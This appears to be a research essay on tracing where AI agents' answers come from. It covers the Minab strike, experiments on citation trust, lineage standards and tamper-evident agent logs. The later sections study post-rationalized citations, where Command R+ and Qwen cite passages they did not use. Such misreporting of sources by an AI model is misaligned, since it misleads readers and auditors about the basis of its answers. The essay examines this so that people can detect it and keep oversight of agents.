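It isn't publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only passed on an existing database entry, or whether it displayed the warnings that CNN's sources described. The Decoder describes a further vetting of targets as optional, and nobody has established whether the school went through it. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Four months after the strike, Amnesty International USA complained that there was still no further information on AI's possible role in the decision.

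Even less is known about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Defense One (2026) describes it as one part of the larger Maven system. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. However, according to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know if or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. It is hard to see how the source could know this when the chief executive did not, unless the source meant only what the software was set up to do.

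Examining today's system may not help. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). To find out what Claude received and produced in February, investigators would need the system records from that time, and asking a model now would be useless. Nobody has reported that a model's output identified the data behind the decision to strike the school. Minab therefore gives no evidence on whether such statements by AI agents are accurate, but it does give evidence on what happens to information about the age of data in a large organization under pressure.

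### A missing warning and a bypassed warning

Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts seem to disagree about whether the warnings appeared. Bloomberg reports that some staff expected a flag that apparently never came, while CNN reports that commanders bypassed flags that did appear. Both can be true if the alerts appeared in the platform where staff developed targets but not on the Maven screens that others used later. The accounts may also describe different people, since a commander can know about a warning that another officer never sees.

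A warning is missing when the people deciding never receive the information that would have shown them something was wrong. The analyst's note from 2019 is the clearest case in Minab. Linking the systems, so that a note about a site appears with every other record of that site, would have addressed this directly. Better reporting by an AI agent could also fix this kind of failure, but only if the agent could search both systems. An agent with access only to the main database could have correctly reported its source and the source's date and still called the school a military base.

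When the people deciding see a warning that the data are old and bypass it, more disclosure does little, because they already know. The software could instead block the target until someone has checked it, much as some AI memory systems block the use of stale facts. Or it could let a commander override the warning only by signing for it and giving a reason.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A block could delay an attack on a real and urgent threat, and hurried staff might enter a new date without looking at a new image, replacing an accurate date with a false one. A signature wouldn't stop a determined commander, but it would show investigators who had overridden which warning. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

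The missing note probably also made the warnings easier to bypass. When an alert shows only that data are old, the commander has to guess whether they are still correct. For a military base, they usually are, because bases seldom move. If 99 percent of old entries are still correct, a commander who ignores the alert on any one target will nearly always be right, but one who ignores it on a thousand targets will approve about ten strikes on the wrong place, with no way to tell from the alert which ten. The analyst's note could have identified one of them because it described what had changed at that address. Commanders in a hurry might not have read it, but to approve the strike, those who did would have had to dismiss the report of a football pitch as well as the old date.

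## Experiments on whether readers use citations and dates

According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed the warnings about old targeting data because they were in a hurry. A buyer with two weeks before placing an order has time to open a price list the agent links to, but studies of ordinary readers suggest that most wouldn't open it, and that the link would still make them trust the agent's answer slightly more.

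A displayed source can affect how much readers trust an answer, how much they check it and how well they decide, but a change in one doesn't always bring a change in the others. One buyer may see a link to the price list and feel surer of the 42 cents without opening it. Another may open the list but overlook its date, so checking doesn't improve the decision. Trust is the easiest to measure because researchers only need to ask for a rating.

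### Trust in links that few people open

Suppose readers assume that an answer with a link is probably correct because anyone could check it, and so they don't check it themselves. The link would then raise their trust by the same amount whether the page behind it supports the answer, contradicts it or doesn't exist. A company could make people trust its agent more by adding links, without making the agent more accurate.

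Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide the best evidence for this view. They showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Each answer had the same wording for everyone, but only some participants saw it with links. Participants rated the answer's accuracy, completeness and three similar qualities on a seven-point scale. Links raised the average rating by 0.091 points, equivalent to one participant in eleven giving a rating one point higher.

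For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by only 0.021 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question than those who didn't, but Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed the bad links. The experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

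The researchers left out the other two questions because Google's answers to them were already wrong. The AI's answer on how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation and cited an article on fighting deflation. Its answer on a vaccine booster gave a much narrower age range than the article it cited. Links clearly raised trust in only three answers, including the inflation answer but not the vaccine answer.

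Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how relevant and random citations affect trust. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They saw no citations, one or five. For some participants, the software picked the citations at random from those for other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After allowing for age, education and other differences between participants, citations added 0.39 points, but picking them at random reduced that gain by 0.27. Trust was therefore about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none.

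Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. Their evidence for this is weak, because the 0.13-point gap could easily be chance, and their analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. Relevance probably did matter to readers. But even the relevant citations were post-rationalized, meaning that software found them on Google after ChatGPT had written the answer, so readers trusted the answers more because of pages the model had not used.

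*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that citing more sources isn't a reliable sign of accuracy when chatbots answer questions about the news, which was also true of the election answers.

### How often people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked ordinary results on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. The data can't show whether the summaries caused this difference. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, so the true figure may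 be a little higher than 1 percent.

People seem to check citations more when a researcher has asked them to judge the answers, though still not often. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, and participants did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent. Of the people who saw five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one, although people are also more likely to move the mouse over a citation by accident when there are five. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked citations most with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12 percent, yet their satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5.

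Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* reports much higher figures from a survey by the research firm GWI. In that survey, 50 percent of people who use AI search every day click through to a cited source, compared with 14 percent of those who use it least. This may not conflict with the browsing data if the survey counted people rather than visits. Someone who sees ten summaries a day and opens one source a week would be in the 50 percent but would open a source for fewer than 2 percent of summaries.

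Links that increase a buyer's trust without leading to more checking or better decisions can leave the buyer worse off than having no links. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 recommendations rest on outdated prices, and the buyer, who can't tell which, phones the supplier about 30. On average, the calls catch three of the ten. If links make the buyer trusting enough to phone about only 10 recommendations, the calls catch one on average. The buyer makes 20 fewer calls but places two more bad orders, and is worse off if a bad order costs more than ten calls. Links that helped the buyer pick out the ten outdated recommendations would be worth having even if they lowered trust.

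### Whether readers decide better

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured decisions directly. They gave 308 US adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time, and then submitted their own. Some of Theta's answers came with three links, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with both and some with neither.

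| What came with Theta's answer | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which raised their overall accuracy from about 45 to 53 percent. They still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources.

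Participants rated the justification for Theta's wrong answers higher with sources (3.90 out of 7) than without (2.81), but they accepted those answers less often when sources were given. Ratings alone would have suggested that the sources misled people. For the same reason, Li and Aral's trust ratings are weak evidence of what their participants would have done with the answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but didn't click and about 20 percent when there were no links. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference, since people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. But 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the sources contradicted it.

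The sources could contradict Theta because they were real and mostly accurate. An outdated price list would not reveal the error, because it has the same outdated price as the agent's answer. A buyer who opens the list finds 42 cents there and feels reassured, unless they also look at the date. Kim and colleagues' result therefore supports showing sources to protect against an agent that misreads good data, but it gives much less support for showing them to protect against old data.

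Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two answers was more trustworthy, when one was objectively better. People chose the better answer more often when they saw additional information, such as where an answer came from, but the clarity of each answer and what they already knew also influenced their choices.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which pointing at a number opens a panel with the steps that produced it, for example which customers the software selected and which two percentages it subtracted. In one experiment, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten statements about an online shop from -3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. People who saw no explanation rated the wrong statements at +1.63 on average,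 while those who saw the steps rated them at -2.17. The steps also raised ratings of the correct statements, from +1.11 to +2.79.

These effects are far larger than those of links, but the researchers marked the errors in red, so participants may have looked at the color rather than the steps. A third group saw the program code with no red marks and rated the wrong statements at 0.03. This suggests that a record of the steps can make people more doubtful of wrong statements even without red marks, at least when they can read the record, since most of this group had some programming experience.

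### Dates and staleness warnings

No published experiment seems to have compared readers who were shown the age of the data behind an AI answer with readers who weren't, or tested the effect of warning readers that the data might be out of date. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

Pilots receive weather images that combine data from several ground radars, so the images are out of date when they reach the cockpit. *The Effect of Time Display Format on Cognitive Performance* reports that pilots tend to overlook this delay or underestimate how much it matters, and that few studies have looked at how to display the time. If pilots overlook the age of an image when their safety depends on it, a small date under an answer may not be enough for a buyer. The comparison is loose, because a storm changes much faster than the price of boxes and a cockpit is busier than a purchasing office.

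Newspapers have had to make similar choices. In 2019 the Guardian moved its warning about old stories from below the time stamp to above the headline and highlighted it in yellow (Tobitt, 2019, *Guardian adds more-obvious warnings to old stories*). According to Poynter, a journalism institute, the Guardian labels only news stories because it worries that overuse would desensitize readers. These choices reflect editors' guesses about what readers will notice rather than measurements.

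Experiments on other kinds of warning show that readers respond to them. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested 2,049 people and found that warning labels lowered trust in false information, and that labels from AI worked slightly better than those from fact checkers or other sources. A warning that information is old is harder to act on, because old information is often still correct. Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting, with orange for doubtful statements and green for well-supported ones. It lowered trust in the answers by 0.157 points, even though some of it was green, so readers who overlooked a bad link evidently did notice the highlighting.

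Lower trust is no more useful than higher trust if it applies equally to good and bad answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain a model was. With one of them, people clicked links 20.4 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and 11.8 percent when it was right. Without any such display, there was no clear difference. A warning that data is old might also lead readers to check the answers that are more likely to be wrong, but if only some answers carry one, readers may assume that the rest are current.

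Researchers could test this by adapting Kim and colleagues' design. Participants would get recommendations based on both current and outdated price lists, and half would see each list's as-of date. If dates help, those participants should phone more often about the outdated lists but no more often about the current ones. The test could also compare "prices of 15 August" with "prices valid until 30 November", since AI models did better when told when evidence expired than when given a date alone.

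### What a source is worth if few people open it

Even if the person who receives an answer never opens the source, someone else might. Search Engine Journal reports Google's claim that more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month. If each of them saw only one overview and opened sources as rarely as Chapekis and colleagues' panel did, they would open sources about 25 million times a month. A few people who report a bad source could get an answer corrected for everyone. Such reports are less useful for the agent choosing boxes, because only one buyer sees that recommendation.

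The buyer's company could have an auditor check a sample instead. If 5 percent of an agent's citations don't support its statements, an auditor who checks 50 citations at random has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that doesn't. That is little work for a company that places a thousand orders a year, but the auditor can do it only if the agent has named its sources.

Software could check all of them. Law and colleagues propose having a second agent redo the calculation behind each claim and mark errors in red. Because their experiment showed people these marks, it is a good test of whether people act on errors that software has found, but not of whether they can find errors themselves. Similarly, a program could open the August price list, look for a newer one and warn the buyer.

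These checks help the buyer only if they happen before the order goes out on 20 December. They also don't catch a citation that supports the answer but that the agent never used. They are a reason to record sources, but not necessarily to display them. If links mainly make buyers more trusting, a company could log the sources for auditors and software, and show the buyer only the as-of date and any warnings from the checks.

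## Records of data lineage kept by pipelines and agent systems

The argument for having the software around an agent record where its data came from is similar to the argument for expense receipts, which companies require because even honest employees can misremember what they spent. The software logs each event as it happens, so the entry doesn't depend on what the model reports or how it later explains its answer. The log also includes documents that the agent opened but never cited, some of which may contradict its answer.

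Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and classified records by how they are produced. An "instrumented" record comes directly from the running software, an "inferred" one is a judgment made afterwards by a person or model, and a "declared" one is the agent's own report, such as a citation it writes. Wang and colleagues consider declared records the weakest, because a citation need not support the claim next to it. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing agents' work, also favors inspecting what an agent did over relying only on its explanations.

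Logs also work the same way with any model, whereas a company that relies on self-reports has to retest their accuracy with every new model. Companies already know how to keep such logs because they have long kept them for data pipelines, which are chains of programs that copy and transform data between databases.

### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a general vocabulary for provenance. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or any running software, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

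When the clerk converts the supplier's dollar prices to euros, the price list and the exchange rate are entities. The conversion is an activity that uses both and generates a new entity, the spreadsheet. The clerk is the agent responsible for the conversion.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", data that change can be recorded as more than one entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can count as two entities. Similarly, the price list on a supplier's website in September and the page at the same address in December can be two entities. The record of what the clerk used then stays correct even if the supplier edits the page.

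W3C also notes that an entity can't affect an activity before the activity begins to use it, so a log can rule out sources. If a system writes its answer at 10:02 and searches for supporting pages at 10:03, none of those pages shaped the answer, and any citations to them are post-rationalized.

It is easier to use a log to rule out a source than to confirm that an output derives from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from the paint. W3C's model can record that one thing derives from another, but W3C deliberately left open how to establish this.

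### Jobs, datasets and freshness checks

OpenLineage is an open standard for producing lineage records automatically. Its *Object Model* consists of jobs, such as a nightly import of prices, and the datasets they read and write, such as tables. A job sends one event when it starts and another when it completes or fails. According to OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility*, an event generally includes its type, creator and time, and can add details about the job, run, inputs and outputs. In an OpenLineage sample event, a job named "process_taxes" finishes at 20:52 on 28 December 2020 and outputs a table of unpaid taxes.

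Software then joins the events from many jobs. If one job writes a table and another reads it, the table connects the two, so nobody has to describe the whole chain. However, an event that lists three input tables and two output tables doesn't show which input fed which output. Software that assumes every input fed every output will draw six links, some of them probably false. A newer part of the standard lets a job record the actual links, and software following OpenLineage is then not supposed to add the assumed ones.

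An AI agent that reads sixty pages and writes five sentences has the same problem on a larger scale, with 300 possible links between pages and sentences. In an ordinary pipeline, a programmer can find the real links by reading the code that determines where each column goes, but a language model has no such code.

Pipelines can also check freshness automatically. According to dbt's *freshness*, staff using dbt, a tool that companies use to transform data in their databases, can set how old a table's newest data can be before a check reports a warning, and how old before it reports an error. In one dbt example, the general limits are 12 hours for a warning and 24 for an error, but a table of orders triggers a warning after 6 hours. When a table is stale, the check ends with a failure code, which other software can use to avoid passing the data on.

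Such a check can miss a lot of old data. It tests only the newest record, so a table of a thousand prices passes if one of them changed this morning. dbt's example also appears to measure age from when the pipeline loaded the data, so the August price list would pass indefinitely if a job reloaded it every night. A company can base the check on as-of dates instead, but only if its suppliers provide them.

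### What supervisors found at banks

Large banks have strong reasons to track lineage, and supervisors check whether they do. In response to the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, issued its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), usually known as BCBS 239. According to the principles, the crisis revealed that many banks couldn't add up their risks fully, quickly and accurately.

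Ten years later, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covered 31 of the world's most important banks. Seven years after the banks were expected to comply, only two complied fully with every principle, and no principle was fully met by all 31. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of risk reports fell between 2019 and 2022, although stricter inspections may explain part of the fall. Most banks got one of the top two ratings on the principles, so many of the failures were probably small.

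The Committee based these ratings on data from June 2022, which were 17 months old when the ratings were published and are now more than four years old. Banks may have improved since. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) gives no new ratings but still calls lineage a challenging part of the principles. It mentions old computer systems, scattered data, and lineage that keeps changing.

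European supervisors have similar complaints. ECB Banking Supervision's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) reports that a review of lending to small and medium-sized companies found banks using outdated data in their assessments. The supervisor has also renewed its focus on "long-standing deficiencies" in how banks report risk.

Much of the banks' trouble comes from systems that don't fit together. A company that starts using agents today has less of this problem, because an agent's run usually passes through one program, which can log everything from the first day. But the log begins with the document the agent opened, so if that document is the clerk's spreadsheet and nobody recorded the exchange rate, the log won't include it either.

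### Recording an agent's run

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV model to AI agents. In this version, an AI agent is a type of PROV agent, and each tool use or model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and generates a response. Once a programmer adds one line above a tool's code, the software records the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the model records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings.

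The researchers, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, designed this with a metal 3D printer in mind. Sensors measure each layer of metal, a physics model predicts what different settings would do to the next layers, and an analysis program scores the options. An agent that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then picks one. Each choice affects the next, so a single mistake can spread through thousands of layers. With the linked records, an engineer can trace a bad choice back to the sensor data, or forward to every later choice it influenced.

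Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection to the sensors was still under development. They list five kinds of question that people can answer from the records, but don't report how often the answers were complete or how much the recording slowed the system. Their first version recorded only an agent's ID and name, so an engineer comparing two runs couldn't tell from the records whether someone had changed the agent's tools in between.

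One of the five questions asks for the reasoning behind a choice, and the software answers it by retrieving the scores and the model's response. The logged response is still a self-report, so it proves that the model wrote this explanation but not that the explanation is true. Wang and colleagues make the same point about stated reasoning in general, which they classify as "declared".

Many systems keep only a chronological log, which is hard to use when it runs to hundreds of entries. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a method for working out from such a log which steps depended on which. The paper notes that no benchmark with known correct answers exists for the quality of this kind of provenance, and that the method hasn't been tested on very long logs. *LEDGER* arranges the records around the agent's claims, so that a reviewer can go straight from a claim such as "42 cents" to the evidence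 for it.

### Date fields in the Model Context Protocol

Software needs no help from the source to log when an agent received a document, but it can log the as-of date automatically only if the source supplies one in machine-readable form.

Many agents get data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to files, databases and tools. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) includes an optional field for the date a document was last modified. This date can make old data look new. If the supplier corrects a spelling mistake in its 15 August price list on 3 December, the modification date becomes 3 December, even though the prices haven't changed. The previous version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2025) even gave the time when someone attached a document as an example of what this field might contain.

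The July 2026 version has a second field related to freshness. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now state how long the receiving software may treat certain results as fresh, including the contents of documents. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this "a freshness hint, not a guarantee", since the data may change before the time runs out. The time starts when the software receives the document, so if a server sends the August list on 6 December with an allowance of one day, the list counts as fresh until 7 December, although its prices are 113 days old.

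This field is meant to prevent unnecessary downloads, so it doesn't show how old the facts are. Tool call results are also not required to include it, although agents might need it most there because an agent that searches a database often gets its data through a tool call.

Under the caching rules, the software may give the agent an old copy if a new download fails, perhaps because the supplier's server is down. The log should then show both when the software received that copy and when the agent read it. Otherwise a page downloaded last week will look as though the agent fetched it today.

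These fields don't include an as-of date. A company can add one to its own log, but a program or a model has to fill it in. It has to find the line "prices as of 15 August" at the top of the price list, for example, and it may copy the wrong date. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the retrieval time is instrumented and the as-of date is usually inferred. The software is therefore more likely to get the as-of date wrong, even though that date matters most to the buyer.

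The July version also phases out MCP's own logging feature and recommends alternatives such as OpenTelemetry, a general standard for tracing what software does. This version describes how to send an identifier for the run with each request, so a company can match its agent's log with the logs of the servers the agent called. Such identifiers would also help when one agent passes its findings to another, because citations can get lost at that step.

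### The record behind one sentence

Suppose the agent tells the buyer, "Supplier A is cheapest at 42 cents a box." The log of its run on 6 December might contain these entries.

| Time | Step | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Query | Search of the company's files for "cardboard box prices" |
| 10:02:06 | Search result | Price documents from suppliers A, B and C |
| 10:02:09 | Document opened | Supplier A's list, version 7c1e, published 1 September, as-of date 15 August, €0.42 a box |
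| 10:02:12 | Document opened | Supplier B's quotation, version b40a, published 20 November, no as-of date, $0.52 a box |
| 10:02:15 | Tool result | Exchange rate of 4 December, €0.86 per dollar |
| 10:02:21 | Model call | Name and version of the model, with a copy of the full context |
| 10:02:27 | Answer | "Supplier A is cheapest at 42 cents a box." |

A program computes each short version code from the contents of the file, so any change to the file produces a different code. If the company has also kept a copy of version 7c1e, the buyer can confirm that it listed a price of 42 cents, even after supplier A has replaced the file.

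The log also shows that "cheapest" means only cheaper than supplier B. The search found a price document from supplier C, but the agent never opened it. If C charges 40 cents, the recommendation is wrong, and the buyer wouldn't find this out by checking the sources the agent cited, since both are accurate.

The buyer can also redo the comparison. At the recorded exchange rate, supplier B's 52 US cents come to 44.7 euro cents, so supplier A is 2.7 cents cheaper. B is now cheaper if A has raised its price by more than about 6.5 percent since 15 August, or if A's price hasn't changed but the dollar has fallen below about 81 euro cents. Because the difference is small and A's price is old, it would be worth phoning supplier A before the order goes out on 20 December.

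An honest self-report might have been "Source: supplier A's price list". That is true and much easier to read than the log, but it leaves out supplier C, the exchange rate and the small margin.

A company can have the agent name the document it relied on and have the software copy the version and dates from the log, so the model can't invent a date. If the agent names a document that isn't in the log, the software can reject the citation before the buyer sees it.

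### Storage, privacy and tampering

Storing the logs would cost a company of this size very little. If the agent opens sixty pages per order, each with 10 kilobytes of text, saving one copy of each page takes 600 kilobytes per order, or 0.6 gigabytes a year for a thousand orders. Saving the whole context again at each of, say, forty model calls per order would take up to 24 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap. A service with a million runs a day could fill 24 terabytes daily this way, so it would do better to save each document once and refer to it by its version code. Staff time may well cost more than storage. The Basel Committee describes identifying and maintaining lineage at banks as resource-intensive.

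Privacy is a more serious problem. A log of everything the agent received would include an employee's confidential complaint about a supplier, and might preserve it after the employee had deleted the original. A log that all auditors can search might also show them files they aren't allowed to open, even though Model Context Protocol forbids software from sharing stored copies of private results between users with different permissions.

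For sensitive documents, a company could log only the version code. An auditor could then confirm that a file was the one the agent received, but only if somebody still had the file. Recording everything and limiting who can read it keeps the log more useful, although a buyer without access would have to ask an auditor. Wang and colleagues list privacy-preserving auditing among the field's open problems.

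A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed reported no protection against later changes to the logs. This matters when the company that sells an agent also keeps the log that would show the agent's mistakes, or when the agent can write to the folder that holds the log. One remedy is to include in each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the codes, so a second party should keep a copy of the latest code.

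### What the model knew and what it used

Parametric memory leaves no entry in the log. If the agent had answered "42 cents" without opening any price document, the log would contain only the question, a model call and the answer. Software could flag any price in an answer that neither appears in the saved context nor follows from a calculation. The model's name also gives a rough minimum age for such a price, because a price from parametric memory can't be more recent than the model's training data.

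This check fails when the model's memory and the document agree. If the model had taken the 42-cent figure from its parametric memory, every entry in the table would be the same, even though supplier A's list, like the unused paint in W3C's example, would have contributed nothing to the figure.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat dependence on a document as something people can only infer. The log can still help, because a researcher who wants to alter the document and rerun the model needs the full context and the model's exact version.

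## The planted-text test of whether a cited source was used

Suppose the box agent writes "Supplier A is cheapest at 42 cents a box" and cites supplier A's price list. A researcher with the log of that run adds "cheapest at 42 cents" to the end of another page in the context, such as supplier B's delivery terms, and asks the question again. The price list is still in the context, unchanged, so an agent that cites the document it used has no reason to change its citation. If it now cites the delivery terms, the added words probably caused the change.

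In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) use this test to look for post-rationalization. They argue that adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't affect a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same. They also argue that altering the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or make the model rely on something else. They left the second idea to later work because they thought testing it directly would require a better understanding of what happens inside the model.

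### The original test on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the model received five short Wikipedia passages. It predicted which were relevant and which it would cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations. It attached each citation to a few words of the answer, often only a name.

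One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" appended. In its new answer, the model cited all three passages.

The model cited passages from unrelated questions in 116 of 936 cases (12 percent). The rate was 57 percent (273 of 476) for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent (290 of 525) for passages it had cited for a different statement.

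The paper's best-known result, that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, comes from planting the model's own words in passages it had marked as relevant but not cited. The figure shows how easily those words can lead the model to cite a passage. It doesn't mean that 57 percent of Command R+'s everyday citations are wrong, because in normal use nobody adds the model's words to an uncited passage.

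### A control without planted text

A citation may also change just because the context changed, regardless of which words were added. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and planted them in a passage that the sentence didn't cite.

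In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the Wikipedia article about him. They then took a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentioned the Joker but not Ledger or the film, and added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

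To score an answer, they found the sentence in it that shared the most words with the original sentence and checked whether that sentence now cited the altered passage. They then subtracted the rate at which the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, words planted) − P(model cites the passage, no words planted)

If a model cited the altered passages 14 times in 100 with the planted words and 3 times in 100 without them, the words would account for 11 of the 14 citations.

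The paper's main measure used passages that the model had received but not cited, and for these the second term is zero. Removing the four words restores the original context exactly. Khan and Bhuyan had the model always choose the most likely next word, so it writes its original answer again, which didn't cite the passage for that sentence.

The attributable rate for the main measure was 14.0 percent on Natural Questions (52 of 371 sentences), 9.1 percent on QAMPARI (29 of 319), 14.8 percent on HAGRID (64 of 433) and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth (25 of 864). The first three collections use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and we can't tell from this experiment whether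 their length or the type of page explains the low rate. A company's price lists and delivery notes are not much like Wikipedia or other web pages, so none of these rates is a good forecast for the box agent.

### Rates of 79 to 90 percent that came from how passages were chosen

Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Across the four collections, 78.9 to 89.6 percent of the new answers cited the passage somewhere. Without a control, this would look like proof that the model almost always follows the planted words.

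But they had chosen these passages because the original answer cited them, so the citation rate with nothing planted was already 100 percent. Planting the words lowered the rate, presumably because the altered context sometimes led to a different answer that dropped the citation. Crediting the planted words for the remaining citations is therefore a mistake.

The results for Natural Questions show how much depends on the choice of passage and on which citations count.

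| Where the words were planted | Which citations count | Words planted | Nothing planted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage the model had not cited | Only in the matching sentence | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Passage from another question | Only in the matching sentence | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 |
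| Passage cited for another sentence | Only in the matching sentence | 9 of 69 (13.0%) | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

When they counted only the matching sentence, the planted words attracted citations at a rate close to that for uncited passages. This estimate rests on 69 sentences, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 22.5 percent. The 55 percent that Wallat and colleagues report for similar passages doesn't need the same recount, because they counted only citations attached to the planted statement.

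Khan and Bhuyan needed a separate control run for passages taken from another question, because both the passage and its planted words were new to the context. Without planted words, these passages were cited in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models and collections they tested.

### Why 57 percent and 14 percent are not comparable

The gap between 57 percent and 14 percent must come from differences between the experiments other than the control. Both numbers are for Natural Questions passages that the model hadn't cited, and the control rate for these passages is zero, so subtracting it changed nothing.

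The most important one is probably the number of citations allowed. Command R+ could cite several passages for the same few words, and cited three on average, so it could add the planted passage and keep its original citations, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the planted passage only by dropping the correct one, which is a worse fault than adding a doubtful fourth source.

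The two papers also count differently. Wallat and colleagues planted words in 702 uncited passages but kept only the 476 cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, since they couldn't compare citations for a missing statement. If they had counted the other 226 as citations that didn't move, the rate would have been 39 percent. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. They point out that the words they plant reappear in 60 to 74 percent of answers even without planting, because the model wrote those words in the first place.

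Command R+ had also marked all of its uncited passages as relevant, whereas Qwen's had only been returned by the search. The models also differ in size and training. Neither paper tested both models under the same rules, so their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

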